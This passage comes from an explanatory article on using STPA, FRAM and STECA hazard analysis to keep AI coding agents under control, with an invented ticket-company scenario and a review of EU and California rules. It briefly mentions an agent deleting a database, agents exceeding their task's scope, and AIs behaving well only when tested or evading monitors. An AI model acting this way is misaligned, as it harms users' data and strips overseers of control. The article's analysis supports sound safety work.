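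One of the eight hazards in the STPA is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or how independently it works. The researchers derived two main constraints from it, which in paraphrase are:

1. The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy.
2. If the model goes beyond what the safeguards can handle, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

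The second constraint is more practical, because the first works only if somebody always knows what the model can do. The FRAM analysis suggests checking when a company switches to a new model, because the agent's abilities can change suddenly while the monitoring still suits the old model. The company could test its monitoring against each new model before employees start using it.

Safeguards can also weaken gradually. Employees may add exceptions to permission rules, delete alerts that have never caught a problem, and send more changes to the same number of reviewers. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they can weaken every safeguard at the same time.

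The STPA also showed that delay can make a correct command useless. The company's safety team might stop the agent only after it has done harm, because the warning arrived late or getting a decision took too long. The researchers assumed that a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds to do so. A warning may also arrive after a reviewer has approved the agent's code.

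With STECA, the researchers identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the public record. The documents let a senior executive approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but don't specify what feedback that executive receives. They also mention an ability to pause or restrict a model, but not who has it. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have settled these points internally, but outsiders can't verify this.

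The researchers say they have not confirmed that any of their hazards occur in practice. Anthropic's three months of unreviewed test logs show that slow detection is a real problem. But those logs came from security tests rather than everyday coding, and the earliest incident happened before the study appeared, so the logs don't confirm a prediction.

### An agent, a reviewer and an engineer

According to the STECA analysis, code reviewers judge individual changes, not their combined effect. A reviewer can also miss a conflict between a change that is harmless on its own and someone else's work, as in this invented example.

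At a company that sells concert tickets online, an AI agent changes the software, and a reviewer has to approve each change. A deployment program then installs the change on the live system. It also resets the system's settings to match the company's official record, so that old temporary settings don't pile up.

Every hour, a cleanup program deletes bookings that have no matching payment. An engineer needs to move the payment records to a new database. Paid bookings will look unpaid during the move, so the engineer first switches off the cleanup program by hand. Meanwhile, the agent corrects a spelling mistake in the confirmation email. The reviewer sees that the correction is harmless and approves it. The deployment program installs the correction and resets the settings, which switches the cleanup program back on. When the cleanup program next runs, it deletes thousands of paid bookings.

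| Controller | Process model | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | This change affects only one email | Installing any change resets the settings |
| Engineer | The cleanup program will stay off until I switch it on | The next installation will switch it on |
| Deployment program | A setting that differs from the record is out of date | The engineer needs that setting |

This is an unmonitored interaction. Every part worked as designed, and nobody had the job of comparing the agent's changes with the engineer's work. A more careful reviewer wouldn't have helped, because there was nothing wrong with the correction. In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is that the deployment program installs a change while an engineer is relying on a setting that the installation will reset. This constraint removes the conflict:

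*The deployment program must not reset a setting that someone has changed by hand until that person confirms that the work is finished.*

The constraint works like the fitter's padlock. It protects the bookings whatever the agent's change contains, even if the reviewer doesn't know about the database move.

A human programmer's spelling correction would have done the same damage, but an agent can make the accident much more likely by producing more changes. Suppose the move takes two hours and changes are installed at random times of day. The chance of at least one change during the move is about 22% with three changes a day and about 96% with 40.

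The constraint can also prolong an outage. Thomas and colleagues describe a scenario in which an engineer has made an emergency fix by hand, and the system then blocks a return to an earlier version because that would overwrite the fix. If the current version is failing, the block keeps it in place. The ticket company would therefore need to let someone on duty override the block, after seeing which setting it protects and trying to reach the engineer.

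A team using STPA could find the original conflict by asking when installing a correct change would be dangerous, provided someone on the team knew about the reset.

### Objections to analysing AI this way

One objection is that nobody can list an AI agent's actions in advance. Analysts can get around this by using broad categories. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives its coding agent only two control actions, writing code and running commands. But broad categories make the entries vague. One entry is that the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task. That is a danger, but an engineer can't tell from it which commands to block. Broad categories work best when they lead to a constraint that holds whatever the agent does, such as the one for the ticket company.

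Another objection is that an AI's process model is hard to inspect. An analyst can find out which reading the pump controller uses, but can't open an AI model and read a list of its beliefs. Barrett and colleagues reply that people's beliefs are also hard to inspect, and STPA has long covered systems that include people. They accept that the comparison has limits, since an AI may act much faster than a person and may be able to deceive on a larger scale. An analyst can still study what the supervisors believe about the AI, such as whether they overestimate its abilities or don't know that an update has changed its behaviour.

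This doesn't help much if the AI behaves well only when tested, because the supervisors' beliefs will then rest on misleading evidence. FRAM is particularly unsuited to an agent that deliberately avoids its monitors, because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions.

AI deployments may also change faster than anyone can analyse them. Google's analysis of the road-closure system took 26 hours, which suggests that an analysis can be quick, at least for a small system. A company wouldn't need to start again after every update. The ticket company's constraint would still apply if it replaced its agent with a better one, although it should recheck the rest of the analysis after adopting a new model or granting a new permission.

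Finding people to do the work may be harder. Holthaus reports that only about half of those who registered for Google's first three-day STPA workshop attended, and that most people who took the workshop didn't then try the method on their own systems. Language models can list hazards faster, but someone still has to judge the results. Reading the trail guide's 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take more than 19 hours. Hong and colleagues warn against relying too much on the models, and suggest that developers without safety training may produce a more superficial analysis.

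Outsiders who analyse AI companies have to rely on public documents. The June 2026 study found these more useful than expected, but they describe how work is supposed to happen. They can't show whether reviewers are getting less careful or how many permission exceptions have built up. An analysis based on them is best treated as a list of questions for the company, because only the company can find out whether a hazard is real unless it shares more data. The June 2026 study suggests that companies publish summary figures, such as how long it takes to act on an alert, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

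### What the rules require

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Providers will have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout a system's life. They must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

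The Act doesn't prescribe STPA or any other method of hazard analysis. It probably wouldn't cover the ticket company's coding agent, because the high-risk category is mostly for uses such as hiring, credit decisions and the safety of critical infrastructure. Even if the Act applied, the company could appoint a competent reviewer with the power to reject any change and still lose the bookings.

Separate rules cover the developers of the most powerful models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of AI, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking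 Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* argues that neither set of rules defines loss of control precisely enough to guide consistent oversight, and that current AI regulation generally doesn't require companies to disclose how well their safeguards are working over time.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published guidance on AI in industrial control, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators of plants and infrastructure to keep people involved in important decisions and to have failsafes ready in case the AI goes wrong. The guidance isn't binding. Even if a plant followed it by having an operator approve each of an AI system's commands, the operator could still approve starting a pump while a fitter was clearing its strainer, if the operator didn't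 know that the housing was open.
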